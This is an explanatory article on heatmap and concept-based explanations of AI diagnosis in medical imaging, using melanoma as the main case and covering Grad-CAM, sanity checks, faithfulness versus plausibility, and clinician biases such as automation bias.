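# Heatmaps and concept-based explanations of AI diagnosis in medical imaging, with skin cancer as the main case

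## What does it mean to explain an AI diagnosis of a skin lesion?

An explanation of an AI diagnosis describes what in the image led the system to that diagnosis. In medical imaging, it usually takes one of two forms. A heatmap, also called a saliency map, is laid over the image and marks the regions that most influenced the system's output. A concept-based explanation links the diagnosis to findings that a clinician can look for in the image, such as an irregular border. Researchers disagree about whether heatmaps help clinicians catch a system's mistakes or only make its answers more convincing. Skin cancer is a good case for studying this question because dermatologists already diagnose it from named visible findings, and a biopsy can later show whether a diagnosis was correct.

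### The diagnostic task

Melanoma is a cancer of the skin's pigment-producing cells. It causes most deaths from skin cancer, and patients do best when a surgeon removes it early. A nevus, or mole, is a benign growth of the same family of cells. To tell the two apart, a doctor looks through a dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier that reduces glare from the skin's surface and makes the colours and small structures beneath it easier to see. A photograph taken through a dermatoscope is called a dermoscopic image.

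Many nevi show a regular network of brown or black lines, like a honeycomb. In a melanoma, the lines may be thick and the holes uneven. *Dermoscopic Interface Features in Melanoma–Seborrheic Keratosis Collision Tumors* (Meduri, Ambrogio and colleagues, 2026) describes an asymmetric spread of colours and structures as typical of melanoma. Another sign is the blue-white veil, which Dermoscopedia's *Melanoma (overview of features)* defines as a structureless area of merging blue under a white film like ground glass. Doctors have turned such signs into checklists. The three-point checklist, set out in *Dermoscopy as a technique for the early identification of foot melanoma*, gives one point each for marked asymmetry, an atypical network and any blue structure. A lesion with two or more points counts as suspicious.

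No single sign shows for certain whether a lesion is melanoma. Uniform blue-white structures also appear over some blue nevi and over haemangiomas, which are benign growths of blood vessels, according to DermNet's *Dermoscopy of melanoma* (2008). The signs of an early melanoma can be subtle, and even a skilled clinician can mistake a melanoma for a benign lesion or the reverse. Clinicians therefore use dermoscopy mostly to decide whether to take a biopsy. The final diagnosis comes from histopathology, the examination of the removed tissue under a microscope.

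An AI system for this task is usually a convolutional neural network. It slides small numerical templates across the image, and each template gives a high value wherever the patch beneath it matches. The resulting grids of values, called feature maps, become the input for further templates, so that later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Giannopoulos, Gillstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm on Lesions*, describe a compact example: six such layers, with between 16 and 128 templates of three by three pixels in each, then one layer that combines everything, then a single output. Their network separated invasive melanomas from melanomas still confined to the outermost layer of the skin, but a network for melanoma against nevus can have the same design. The last step squeezes a raw score $z$ into a number between 0 and 1:

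$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

During training, an algorithm adjusts the templates until $p$ is near 1 for the images that pathologists labelled melanoma and near 0 for the rest. The templates don't have to match networks or veils. They can match any pattern that separates the two groups, including a shortcut, which is a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in the training images but is not a sign of disease, such as surgical ink or a ruler. Giannopoulos and colleagues trained on 1,537 images. Current systems can train on far more, and PanDerm, the model introduced in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, learned general features from over two million images of skin disease.

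### One lesion, three outputs

In an invented example, a man has a brown patch eight millimetres across on his back. The patch has a blue-white veil at the lower left and a thick, uneven pigment network along the upper edge. A nurse has marked the spot for the surgeon, leaving a trace of purple ink along the border next to the veil.

Suppose the system returns only "melanoma, 94%". Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* that a pathology report this short would support few serious decisions. The dermatologist can compare the verdict with her own and ask how often the system has been right about similar lesions, but she cannot examine the grounds for this diagnosis. The percentage corresponds to a raw score of 2.75 in the formula above and expresses how strongly the network favours melanoma. It does not necessarily mean that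 94 of every 100 lesions with that figure are melanomas. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, treat the raw output as an unreliable measure of confidence and correct it by temperature scaling, which divides $z$ by a constant chosen so that the percentages match observed frequencies. If the constant were 2, the same lesion would come out at 80%.

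Now suppose a heatmap accompanies the figure, with a red patch over the lower left. The dermatologist can check that the patch lies on the lesion and not on skin far from it. If she looks closely at the spot, she will find the veil and probably take it for the reason for the score. But the patch also covers the border and the ink, and any of the three could have raised the score. The heatmap supports the claim that the model used this region, but the viewer has to infer which finding it used. Chanda and colleagues call this missing step the interpretability gap.

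The output might instead be a list: melanoma, blue-white veil at the lower left, atypical network at the upper edge, no irregular streaks. Each entry is a claim about the image that a dermatologist can accept or dispute separately. If the system also uses a fixed rule to get from findings to diagnosis, she can check that step too. The system of Chanda and colleagues infers melanoma when it detects at least two melanoma criteria, much as a doctor does with a checklist. If she looks for the veil and sees none, only one criterion is left, and the diagnosis no longer follows under that rule.

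She still cannot see how the network arrived at "veil". It may have learned to output "veil" when there is ink near the lesion. A correct finding also does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, because melanomas share many signs with benign lesions.

### Explanations added afterwards and explanations built in

Post-hoc explanations come from a separate procedure applied to a model after training, which does not change how the model decides. Inherently interpretable models, also called interpretable by design, are instead built so that their own decision process provides the explanation.

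A heatmap can come from a separate method applied to a finished network or from the network itself. Grad-CAM, one of the most common heatmap methods in skin imaging research, takes a finished network and weights its internal feature maps by their gradients. Other networks contain an attention mechanism, which assigns weights to parts of the input on the way to the output, and those weights can be displayed as a heatmap. Concept bottleneck models, among the best-known concept-based approaches, also have the explanation built in. They predict the concepts first and compute the diagnosis from those predictions alone.

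Concept-based explanations can be added after a network has been trained. The standard technique is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). A researcher collects images that show a blue-white veil and a control set that does not, runs both through the trained network, and records the internal values that each image produces. A linear classifier then finds the direction in this internal space that leads from "no veil" to "veil". For each image in a set of melanoma images, the researcher works out whether a small step in that direction would raise the melanoma score. The result is the fraction of images for which it would. This fraction describes the network's behaviour over a class of images, so it does not give the dermatologist a list of findings for the man's back. The network also did not have to use the concept to reach its diagnosis.

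Papers classify these methods inconsistently. Chanda and colleagues count concept activation vectors among the inherently interpretable approaches, while Aktas and colleagues describe them as something a researcher fits to a network's internal features. By the definition used here, vectors fitted to a finished network are post hoc. Chanda and colleagues' own system mixes the two approaches. It bases its diagnosis on the findings it predicts, but uses Grad-CAM to outline where each finding is on the lesion. So readers can't tell from the word "concept" on a product whether the concepts had any part in the decision.

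### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, here an expert in skin lesions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language-processing systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies to images with little change.

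An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. If the ink drove the score for the invented lesion, a heatmap centred on the ink would be faithful but look wrong to the dermatologist, which is useful to her. A heatmap centred on the veil would look right but be unfaithful. Aktas and colleagues consider this second case more worrying, because nobody can tell it by inspection from an explanation that is both plausible and faithful.

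Expert approval of an explanation therefore doesn't show that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. One alternative is to erase the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes.

Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answers. An experiment can therefore show that an explanation helps clinicians without showing that it is faithful.

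Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to built-in explanations. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs to be verified, and cite attention as a case where later work cast doubt on it. They also argue against classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. The practical question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model and use.

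### Confirmation bias, false confirmation and automation bias

Confirmation bias means giving more weight to evidence that supports what a person already believes. For example, a dermatologist who has settled on "nevus" focuses on the regular network in the middle of a lesion and passes over the grey dots at its edge. Clinicians can treat AI advice the same way. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, point out that if clinicians accept AI advice mainly when it matches their first opinion, it no longer works as an independent second opinion.

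False confirmation occurs when an AI system makes the same error as a clinician and so reinforces the clinician's initial mistake. For example, a dermatologist mistakes an early melanoma for a nevus, the system also returns "nevus", and the patient goes home. *AI and XAI Second Opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes such errors as exceedingly difficult to detect, which seems plausible because no disagreement prompts a second look. The term refers to the coincidence of the two errors, which can happen even when the clinician is entirely open-minded, though a biased clinician is less likely to recover from it.

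Automation bias is following a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, including when the advice is wrong. For example, a doctor suspects melanoma but cancels the biopsy because the system returns "nevus, 96%". Rosbach and colleagues class this as a commission error, because she acted on bad advice. An omission error would be overlooking a melanoma because the system did not flag it.

Confirmation bias favours the clinician's first opinion and automation bias favours the machine's. To separate them, an experimenter has to record a diagnosis before showing any advice. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, sort the possible outcomes by whether the clinician was right at first, whether the AI was right, and whether the clinician then changed the diagnosis. Four of the eight combinations are errors:

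- **False confirmation error:** both are wrong, and the clinician keeps the diagnosis.
- **False conflict error:** the clinician gives up a correct diagnosis after wrong advice. Automation bias would produce errors of this type.
- **True conflict error:** the clinician holds on to a wrong diagnosis against correct advice, as confirmation bias would lead one to expect.
- **True confirmation error:** both are right, and the clinician switches to a wrong diagnosis anyway.

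### Measures of accuracy and agreement

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that a reader, human or machine, calls melanoma. Specificity is the share of nevi that the reader calls nevus. With TP and FN for the melanomas caught and missed, and TN and FP for the nevi cleared and wrongly suspected:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

A reader who becomes quicker to suspect melanoma generally gains sensitivity and loses specificity. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is misleading when one diagnosis is much more common than the other. If 20 of 100 lesions are melanomas and the rest are nevi, a reader who calls every lesion a nevus is 80% accurate but misses every melanoma. That reader's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 50%, the same as expected from random guessing.

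*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists several weaknesses of balanced accuracy, including that different pairs of sensitivity and specificity can give the same average. A reader with 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity scores 75%, and so does a reader with 60% and 90%. In the same 100 lesions, the first misses four melanomas and wrongly suspects 24 nevi, while the second misses eight melanomas and wrongly suspects eight nevi. Patients might not consider these results equal, since a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy are very different harms.

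Comparing explanations calls for a measure of overlap, and the usual one is the Dice coefficient. For two sets $X$ and $Y$ it is twice the size of the shared part divided by the sum of the two sizes:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

The Dice coefficient runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Chanda and colleagues use it to compare both lists of findings and regions of the image. If the system names a veil and an atypical network, and the dermatologist names those two and irregular streaks, the score is 0.8. If a heatmap and a dermatologist's outline each cover 1,000 pixels and share 500, the score is 0.5. The score measures plausibility, or how closely the system's explanation resembles the expert's. A heatmap could match the dermatologist's outline of the veil exactly even if the system based its diagnosis on ink next to it.

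## How is a heatmap made, and does it show what the model used?

A heatmap of the man's lesion might highlight the veil or the ink, depending partly on the network and partly on the method that draws the map. Methods calculate different things and often produce different maps of the same image. Grad-CAM is a good place to start because it is very common in skin imaging research.

### Grad-CAM step by step

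*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, which uses the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer. These maps respond to complicated patterns and still record where each pattern is in the image. Later layers don't keep that location. One map might have high values where there is a veil and another where the pigment network is regular, although a map may not match any named finding. The value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is $A^k_{ij}$.

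The network first processes the image and produces a raw score $y$ for melanoma. The software then calculates the gradient of $y$ with respect to every cell of every map, which is the rate at which the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over the $Z$ cells of a map gives that map a single weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

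A positive weight means that more of the pattern would raise the melanoma score, and a negative weight means that it would lower it. The next step multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces every negative total with zero:

$$L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \text{ReLU}(v) = \max(v, 0)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values to show only the regions that support the chosen class. In photographs of everyday objects, negative regions usually belong to some other object, and keeping the negative values made the maps worse at locating the right object.

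A network with two feature maps of two by two cells is enough to show the arithmetic:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the gradients for the cells of $A^1$ are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Their average is 0.5, so $\alpha_1 = 0.5$. If the gradients for $A^2$ are all −1, then $\alpha_2 = -1$, and

$$0.5\,A^1 - 1\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

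Before the last step, the lower right cell counted against melanoma as strongly as the upper left cell counted for it. Afterwards it looks the same as the two cells where the model detected nothing. If the second map responds to a regular pigment network, which is typical of a nevus, the dermatologist cannot tell that the model detected one. A heatmap for "nevus" would reverse the signs of the weights and show the cell, but a display with only the heatmap for the predicted diagnosis leaves it out.

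The averaging also loses information. The one active cell of $A^1$ had a gradient of 0.8, but Grad-CAM multiplied the cell's value by the average gradient, 0.5. HiResCAM, a variant that Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and would give 3.2 for this cell instead of 2.

Finally, the software enlarges the map to the size of the photograph, blending the colours between neighbouring cells. The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used produce maps of 14 by 14 cells. If the photograph of the man's back is 14 millimetres wide, each cell covers a square millimetre of skin, so a thin line of ink and the veil next to it can fall into the same cell. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (Young, Booth and colleagues, 2019) shows a nevus that all 30 networks in the study mistook for melanoma. The nevus contained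 more than one type of pigment network, which can be a marker of melanoma and may have caused the mistake. But the Grad-CAM map covered almost the whole lesion, so it couldn't show whether the pigment networks were the cause. Software also commonly rescales the values before display, so the strongest area on any map looks bright even when the evidence behind it is weak.

### Integrated gradients and occlusion

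Integrated gradients works on the pixels directly. It starts from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, typically all black, fades in the real image $x$ by small steps, and averages the gradient of the score $S$ for each pixel along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The averaging helps with saturation. When a network's score is already near its maximum, small changes to the pixels that raised it may barely affect it, so the gradient at the finished image can be close to zero. The values for all pixels add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline. Occlusion needs no gradients. A program covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. With patches 40 pixels wide on an image 320 pixels square, this takes 64 runs of the network, while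 Grad-CAM needs one run forward and part of one backward. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the two methods highlighted very similar regions in their examples.

### The randomisation tests

In 2018 the main worry was that some heatmaps depended little on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), reasoning that a heatmap of what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. In their first test, they replaced the network's learned values with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about how images relate to labels, so a method that still draws the same heatmap for it cannot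 be showing that relationship.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation traces the score back to the pixels like an ordinary gradient but discards negative values at each layer. Its pictures look detailed, but they barely changed even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values became unrelated to those in the original map almost immediately, but the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network were random, because the formula multiplies the gradient by the image.

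Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture and uses no trained model. Its output looked very similar to some of the heatmaps. They warned that people who mistake such edges for the reason behind a prediction risk confirmation bias. Young and colleagues point out that dermatologists often look for signs of melanoma at a lesion's border, so a map that merely traces the border can seem clinically meaningful. They chose Grad-CAM partly because it had passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, and they confirmed on dermoscopic images that its maps changed when they randomised layers of the network.

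In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attributed the earlier failures to the choice of images. If a picture contains one centred digit on a blank background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, so even a sound method would draw similar maps for both. They built tasks in which only part of the picture determined the right answer. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name only the object from one group, in this case the espresso. Guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed this test because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

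Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) had already found something similar on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. A method passed their test if randomising the network changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM passed on both datasets. Five of the eight methods failed on images of collapsed lungs but only two on images of pneumonia, so whether some methods passed depended on the task.

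Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. These tests usually compare the maps from before and after randomisation using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones, and a low score counts as success. A method that produced pure noise would therefore do very well, because two patterns of random speckle are unrelated. Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive the test. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, whether they are trained or random, so the lake should stay dark in both maps. When they ranked methods by covering the highlighted regions and measuring the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients,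 the reverse of the ranking from randomisation.

The critics disagree about how much a heatmap should change when the model is randomised, but neither group defends a map that doesn't depend on the model. Recent papers mostly treat passing the test as a first requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the objections of Binder and colleagues but still runs the test as a complementary diagnostic. One of its methods, SplitLRP, drew almost identical maps after the last three layers were randomised. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random and adds a second check that shuffles the image's pixels. If Binder and colleagues are right, a method doesn't need to pass any version of the test that requires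 a large change, and a failure is a reason to run a different kind of test. Grad-CAM's passes show that its maps depend on the model, but not that they mark the right regions.

### Erasing what the heatmap marks

Deletion and insertion tests check more directly whether a heatmap shows what the network used. In a deletion test, a program removes patches of the image, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important, and tracks the network's confidence. If the map is faithful, confidence drops early, and the area under the confidence curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most important patches first.

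The difficulty is deciding what "removing" a patch means. Poolpol and colleagues trained a network to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and ran the deletion test with four kinds of removal. Three of them replaced the patch with a fixed brightness. The fourth, attention masking, made the network skip the patch altogether, which is possible in a transformer, a type of network that handles an image as a set of patches. Lower scores are better in this selection of their results:

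| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches were blacked out, removing them in the order given by the Grad-CAM map was hardly better than removing them at random. Poolpol and colleagues think this is because black patches look like nothing in a real scan and disturb the network wherever they are. With attention masking, the difference was large. Grad-CAM also had the best insertion score, 0.637 against 0.505 for a random order. This is some of the better evidence for Grad-CAM, since it shows that the regions it marked mattered to this network on average. However, the network was right on only 57% of the test scans, and the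 ranking might not carry over to a more accurate network.

In a malignant case from the same experiment, all the methods that draw a map for a specific diagnosis highlighted the lesion, but their scores on the deletion test differed considerably. A radiologist comparing the maps would have had little reason to prefer one over another.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what anyone could infer from the values produced by a whole family of methods at once. The methods in this family are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values for all the features (here, pixels) add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, the value the method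 gives a feature depends only on that feature's contribution. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide the output among the features.

A method with these properties can give a feature a value of zero even when the model responds to it. In an invented example, the darkness of the ink runs from 0 to 10, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 6 in the man's photograph. Model A ignores ink. In model B, the score falls by one point for each step of darkness from 0 to 3 and then rises by one point for each further step, so the score at 6 equals the score at the baseline. The two models are otherwise the same, and the ink's contribution is separate from that of the other features. Any complete and linear method must therefore give the ink a value of zero in both models. But making the ink one step darker would raise model B's score by a point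 and leave model A's unchanged, so a user can't conclude from the zero that a model doesn't react to ink.

The main theorem shows that this can always happen. Suppose a user wants to tell models that react to a feature near its present value from models that do not, using only the values that such a method assigns. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising a model that reacts and specificity the chance of recognising one that doesn't, each taken for the least favourable model of its kind. Then

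$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin flip already achieves a sum of 1, so the theorem means that SHAP values alone cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing. Some of the values may still be right.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its present value and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. The second is that the family of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are made of straight pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. Linear models do not, and most methods give the correct answer for them. The result also might not apply to a user who knows more about how the training limits the model.

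Bilodeau and colleagues don't analyse Grad-CAM, and their theorem doesn't cover it, because it discards negative values and so its numbers don't generally add up as completeness requires. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, which answer the question correctly for sufficiently small changes. But in experiments with networks trained on small images of digits, clothing and everyday objects, every method tested, including gradients, performed close to random guessing. The experiments concerned single pixels, which matter less to a doctor than whole regions, although the theorem extends to groups of features.

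As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose asking a precise question and querying the model directly. To find out whether a model reacts to ten pixels of a watermark, they would change those pixels repeatedly and record the output. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are guaranteed to detect a reaction more than 90% of the time without false alarms, though that is a lot of computation for ten pixels.

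### Comparisons with radiologists' outlines

Many evaluations test whether the heatmap covers the abnormality that an expert would outline, which is easier than testing whether it shows what the model used. The CheXlocalize benchmark compared heatmaps with expert outlines on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten findings on a test set of 668 X-rays to create the reference. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings, which showed how closely one expert matches another. The benchmark compared these three radiologists with seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion.

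One score was intersection over union, the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. It is stricter than the Dice coefficient, so two outlines with a Dice coefficient of 0.5 have an intersection over union of 0.33. The other score was the hit rate, the share of images in which the brightest point of the map fell inside the reference outline. All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but averaged over the ten findings, its intersection over union was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower.

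The results varied widely by finding. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists'. The network was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but the heatmap's brightest point landed on the device in only 36% of cases, while the radiologists hit it in more than 90%. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was more than double the radiologists', but its hit rate was not significantly higher. Consolidation can have vague edges, and experts often disagree about where to draw them. The radiologists' overlap was highest for an enlarged heart, and even there it was only 0.72.

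Overlap was lowest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. With each characteristic scaled from 0 to 1, overlap rose by 0.57 from the smallest findings to the largest and fell by 0.43 from the least elongated to the most. The coarse grid probably explains much of this. When a map of 14 by 14 cells is stretched over an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is more than 140 pixels across. A nodule smaller than a cell still appears as a blob at least that size, and a thin tube appears as a broad band. When a patient had several separate abnormalities, the map often joined them into one. For the same reason, Grad-CAM should locate a broad blue-white veil better than fine streaks at the edge of a melanoma.

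Arun and colleagues averaged all the outlines in their training and validation images into one fixed mask and used it for every patient, whatever the X-ray showed. For collapsed lungs, XRAI was the only one of the eight heatmap methods that did significantly better than this mask, and Grad-CAM was not significantly different from it. A network trained specifically to outline collapsed lungs scored 0.404 on their measure of localisation, compared with 0.224 for XRAI and 0.142 for the fixed mask. They recommend using such a network if the aim is to find the abnormality. Although XRAI was the best of the eight methods at locating disease, it failed the randomisation test on both datasets, which puts it among the methods least sensitive to the model.

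### Repeatability

Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice from different random starting points and compared the heatmaps for the same X-rays. They call agreement between these heatmaps repeatability, and agreement between heatmaps from two different types of network reproducibility. For collapsed lungs, two separately trained outlining networks produced nearly identical results (structural similarity 0.976). The most repeatable heatmap method, XRAI, scored 0.643, and the least repeatable scored 0.176. Grad-CAM scored below 0.5 on collapsed lungs but above 0.5 on pneumonia.

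Young and colleagues found the same kind of variation in skin images. They trained 30 networks to separate melanomas from nevi in HAM10000, a public collection of dermoscopic images. Running Grad-CAM twice on the same network and image gave exactly the same map, since nothing in the calculation is random. But three networks with identical overall performance produced visibly different maps. For one melanoma, one network gave the right diagnosis and another gave the wrong one, both with more than 99% confidence. The second network's map highlighted the dark corners of the photograph.

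Low repeatability is awkward for a clinic because a software update could change the explanations without changing the accuracy. But it is only weak evidence that the heatmaps are unfaithful. Young and colleagues' networks also misclassified different images, which suggests that they had learned to rely on different features, so faithful heatmaps of those networks should differ too.

### Why poor overlap does not prove a heatmap unfaithful

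The same caution applies to overlap with an expert's outline. The score can be low because the network used the abnormality but the method drew a bad map, or because the network used something else and the method showed this correctly. Both problems can also occur together, and the score alone can't be used to tell these cases apart. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network can learn that a tube implies a collapsed lung, but much of the tube lies outside the outline of the collapse, so a map that correctly highlighted the tube would still get a lower score.

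The outline may be a poor standard for judging a heatmap. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), a comparison of methods for prostate cancer slides, notes that pathologists' annotations include some healthy tissue around the tumour. An overlap measure can penalise a map for leaving that tissue out. The paper measures faithfulness and localisation separately and finds no consensus on which metrics to use. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) reports accurate tumour classifiers whose Grad-CAM maps matched the annotated tumour poorly, but does not conclude from this that the classifiers relied on anything outside the tumour.

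Good overlap between a heatmap and the lesion isn't conclusive evidence of what the model used either. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026), a study of eye disease in diabetes, treats agreement between heatmaps and experts' outlines as evidence only that the two cover the same area. Recent papers on skin images are not always so careful. *Towards Explainable Skin Cancer Classification* (2025) compares an ordinary network, whose maps spread over the surrounding skin, with a new one whose maps stay on the lesion, and takes this as a sign that the new network is more reliable. But the new network receives a cut-out of the lesion as a second input, so its maps would tend to concentrate there whatever it had learned about melanoma. *Med-CAM* (2026) faults Grad-CAM for highlighting background skin, fine hair and lighting artefacts in HAM10000 images,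 and promotes a rival method, but the networks may have been using the hair and the lighting.

*Interpretable Image-Level Acne Severity Grading via EfficientNet-B0 Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM* (2026) treats a map centred on the affected skin as weak evidence that the network used relevant pixels, and a map centred on hair or background as a warning even when the diagnosis is right. Quantitative evaluation of heatmaps is still less developed for skin than for chest X-rays. *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026) describes it as under-explored for outlining lesions in dermoscopic images, and the comparison in *Towards Explainable Skin Cancer Classification* relies on visual examples.

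For the man with the brown patch, a practical test would be to edit the ink out of the photograph and run the network again. If the 94% fell sharply, the ink had contributed. The edit would have to look natural, because the breast MRI results suggest that a black rectangle over the ink could change the score by itself. For skin images, *CAMEO* (2026) first checks that a map stays essentially the same after an invisible change to the photograph. It also suppresses the measuring ruler, which would otherwise dominate the maps, and repaints the skin around the lesion in a realistic, textured tone without changing the lesion.

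## Why do critics reject heatmaps even when they are accurate?

A dermatologist who has only the heatmap cannot edit the ink out of the man's photograph and run the network again, as a researcher could. Critics argue that the heatmap would serve her badly even if it marked exactly the region the network had used.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes two objections to post-hoc explanations. The first is that they can't be completely faithful to the model. An explanation that reproduced everything a model computes would be the model itself, so anything simpler must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong a tenth of the time, the user doesn't know which tenth to distrust. The second is that even a correct explanation can leave out too much to account for the decision. Her example is heatmaps, which show which parts of an image a network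 used but not how it used them.

### The argument step by step

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, brought the viewer into the argument. As Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, summarise it, they accept that explanations can help describe how a model behaves in general but not that they help with a single patient. Users too often can't tell whether the explanation of one case is sensible, and they fall back on an intuition that nothing supports. Chanda and colleagues connect this to confirmation bias. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

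1. A heatmap shows which region influenced the output, but not which property of that region did.
2. The viewer therefore has to supply the property.
3. Viewers tend to supply one that makes sense to them.
4. So the heatmap reassures the viewer without informing her.

A heatmap can show only a region, because it contains nothing but positions and intensities. Rudin illustrates this with two attention maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", which look essentially the same. She objects to publishing only the map for the correct label, because readers then never see that the same picture could "explain" an absurd answer. Her example doesn't apply to every method. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps differently for each diagnosis, so its maps for melanoma and nevus can differ a good deal. But even a map that is unique to melanoma doesn't include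 the name of the feature it highlights, such as "blue-white veil".

Cinà and colleagues defend explainable AI, but they concede that with images the viewer has to supply the property that the heatmap leaves out. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, and if a heatmap highlights something that a doctor recognises as a kidney, she can't know whether the network recognised a kidney too. In health records, by contrast, each entry already has a name, so if an explanation singles out a patient's glucose level, a clinician can consider whether it is a sensible reason.

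An example from genetics shows how readily experts add their own explanation to a heatmap. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes a system that correctly diagnosed Noonan syndrome from a photograph and produced a heatmap emphasising the eyes. A medical expert said the map helps to emphasise the downward slant of the eye openings, a classic sign of the syndrome. The network may well have used that slant, but the map marked only the eye region, and the expert relied on medical training to identify the slant as the relevant feature.

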